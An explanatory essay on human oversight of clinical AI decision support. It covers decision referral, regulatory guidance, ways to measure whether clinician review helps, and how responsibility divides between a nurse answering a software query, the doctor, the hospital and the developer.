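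Clinicians are a reasonable safeguard against obvious errors, such as an outline in the wrong place. They are much less likely to catch a pneumonia prediction based on bone density, because it can look plausible. It therefore makes sense to let doctors overrule the system without holding them responsible for every hidden fault they miss. The developer chose the training data and could test the model for such faults before selling it, while a doctor who sees one output at a time has little chance of finding them.

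Some designs divide the cases so that nobody has to approve all of them. Habli and colleagues describe "decision referral", a form of deferral in which the AI decides only the cases where it has high certainty, and nobody rechecks them. This makes it clearer who decided what, but because the AI takes the easiest cases, its share of the work is smaller than its share of the cases. Zhu and colleagues propose sending cases to a physician when the anatomy is high-risk or the software's confidence is low. Neither trigger would send the man on the blood thinner to a doctor, so the software would still have to ask about the drug.

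### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance mostly favours having a person approve the output. According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Habli and colleagues report that guidance for Britain's National Health Service requires a human to take the final decision.

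Regulation of the software is uneven. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, while risk scores in emergency departments are often unregulated local products. General-purpose language models in primary care are often unregulated too. The same question about blood thinners could therefore come from a regulated device in one hospital and an unregulated program in another.

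Approval of a device also doesn't show that staff will use it safely. Staff might use an AI approved for screening to make diagnoses, for instance, because they overestimate what it can do. In the UK, one agency regulates medical devices and others, including the Care Quality Commission, oversee how hospitals use them. Habli and colleagues describe attempts to close the gap between these two kinds of oversight.

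A hospital can satisfy a rule that a doctor must make the final decision by adding an "approve" button, even if the doctor has ten seconds to press it and cannot see the missing facts. The hospital would learn more by measuring whether the oversight works. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often clinicians changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Everett and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. If a hospital found that scores fell more often than they rose, it would know that its safeguard was doing harm.

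### Does one answer make the nurse responsible?

Answering a query requires less of the user than giving approval, because she vouches for only one fact. Habli and colleagues argue that accepting a risk requires some understanding of it and some control over it. By that standard, the nurse is responsible for looking at the tablets if she can, reporting what she finds and saying so if she doesn't know. She should not be held responsible for the score's nine inputs, the threshold for sending people home or the rule for using her answer, because she did not choose them.

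If she reads the labels carefully and the man has left his blood thinner at home, her "no" is wrong but she has done her part. If she clicks "no" without looking, she shares the blame. So does a hospital that made the question compulsory, didn't offer "not known" as an answer and gave her no time to check.

A designer can also disguise a request for approval as a request for information. "Does he take a blood thinner?" gets a fact that the software can use, whereas "Have you confirmed that he is safe to go home?" only gets a record that the nurse said "yes". A company worried about being sued has a reason to prefer the second question. Hospitals buying such software should look for questions whose answers never change the output, since those may be there mainly to protect the seller.

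The doctor who discharges the patient makes the whole decision but relies on someone else's answer. Her screen should show that the advice depends on the nurse's answer of "no", which came from the patient. She can then ask him again or knowingly accept the risk.

The hospital should also record the question as the nurse saw it, whether the score was visible at the time, her answer and its source, and the advice before and after she answered. If the man bleeds at home, investigators could then tell whether she was mistaken or the software misused a correct answer.
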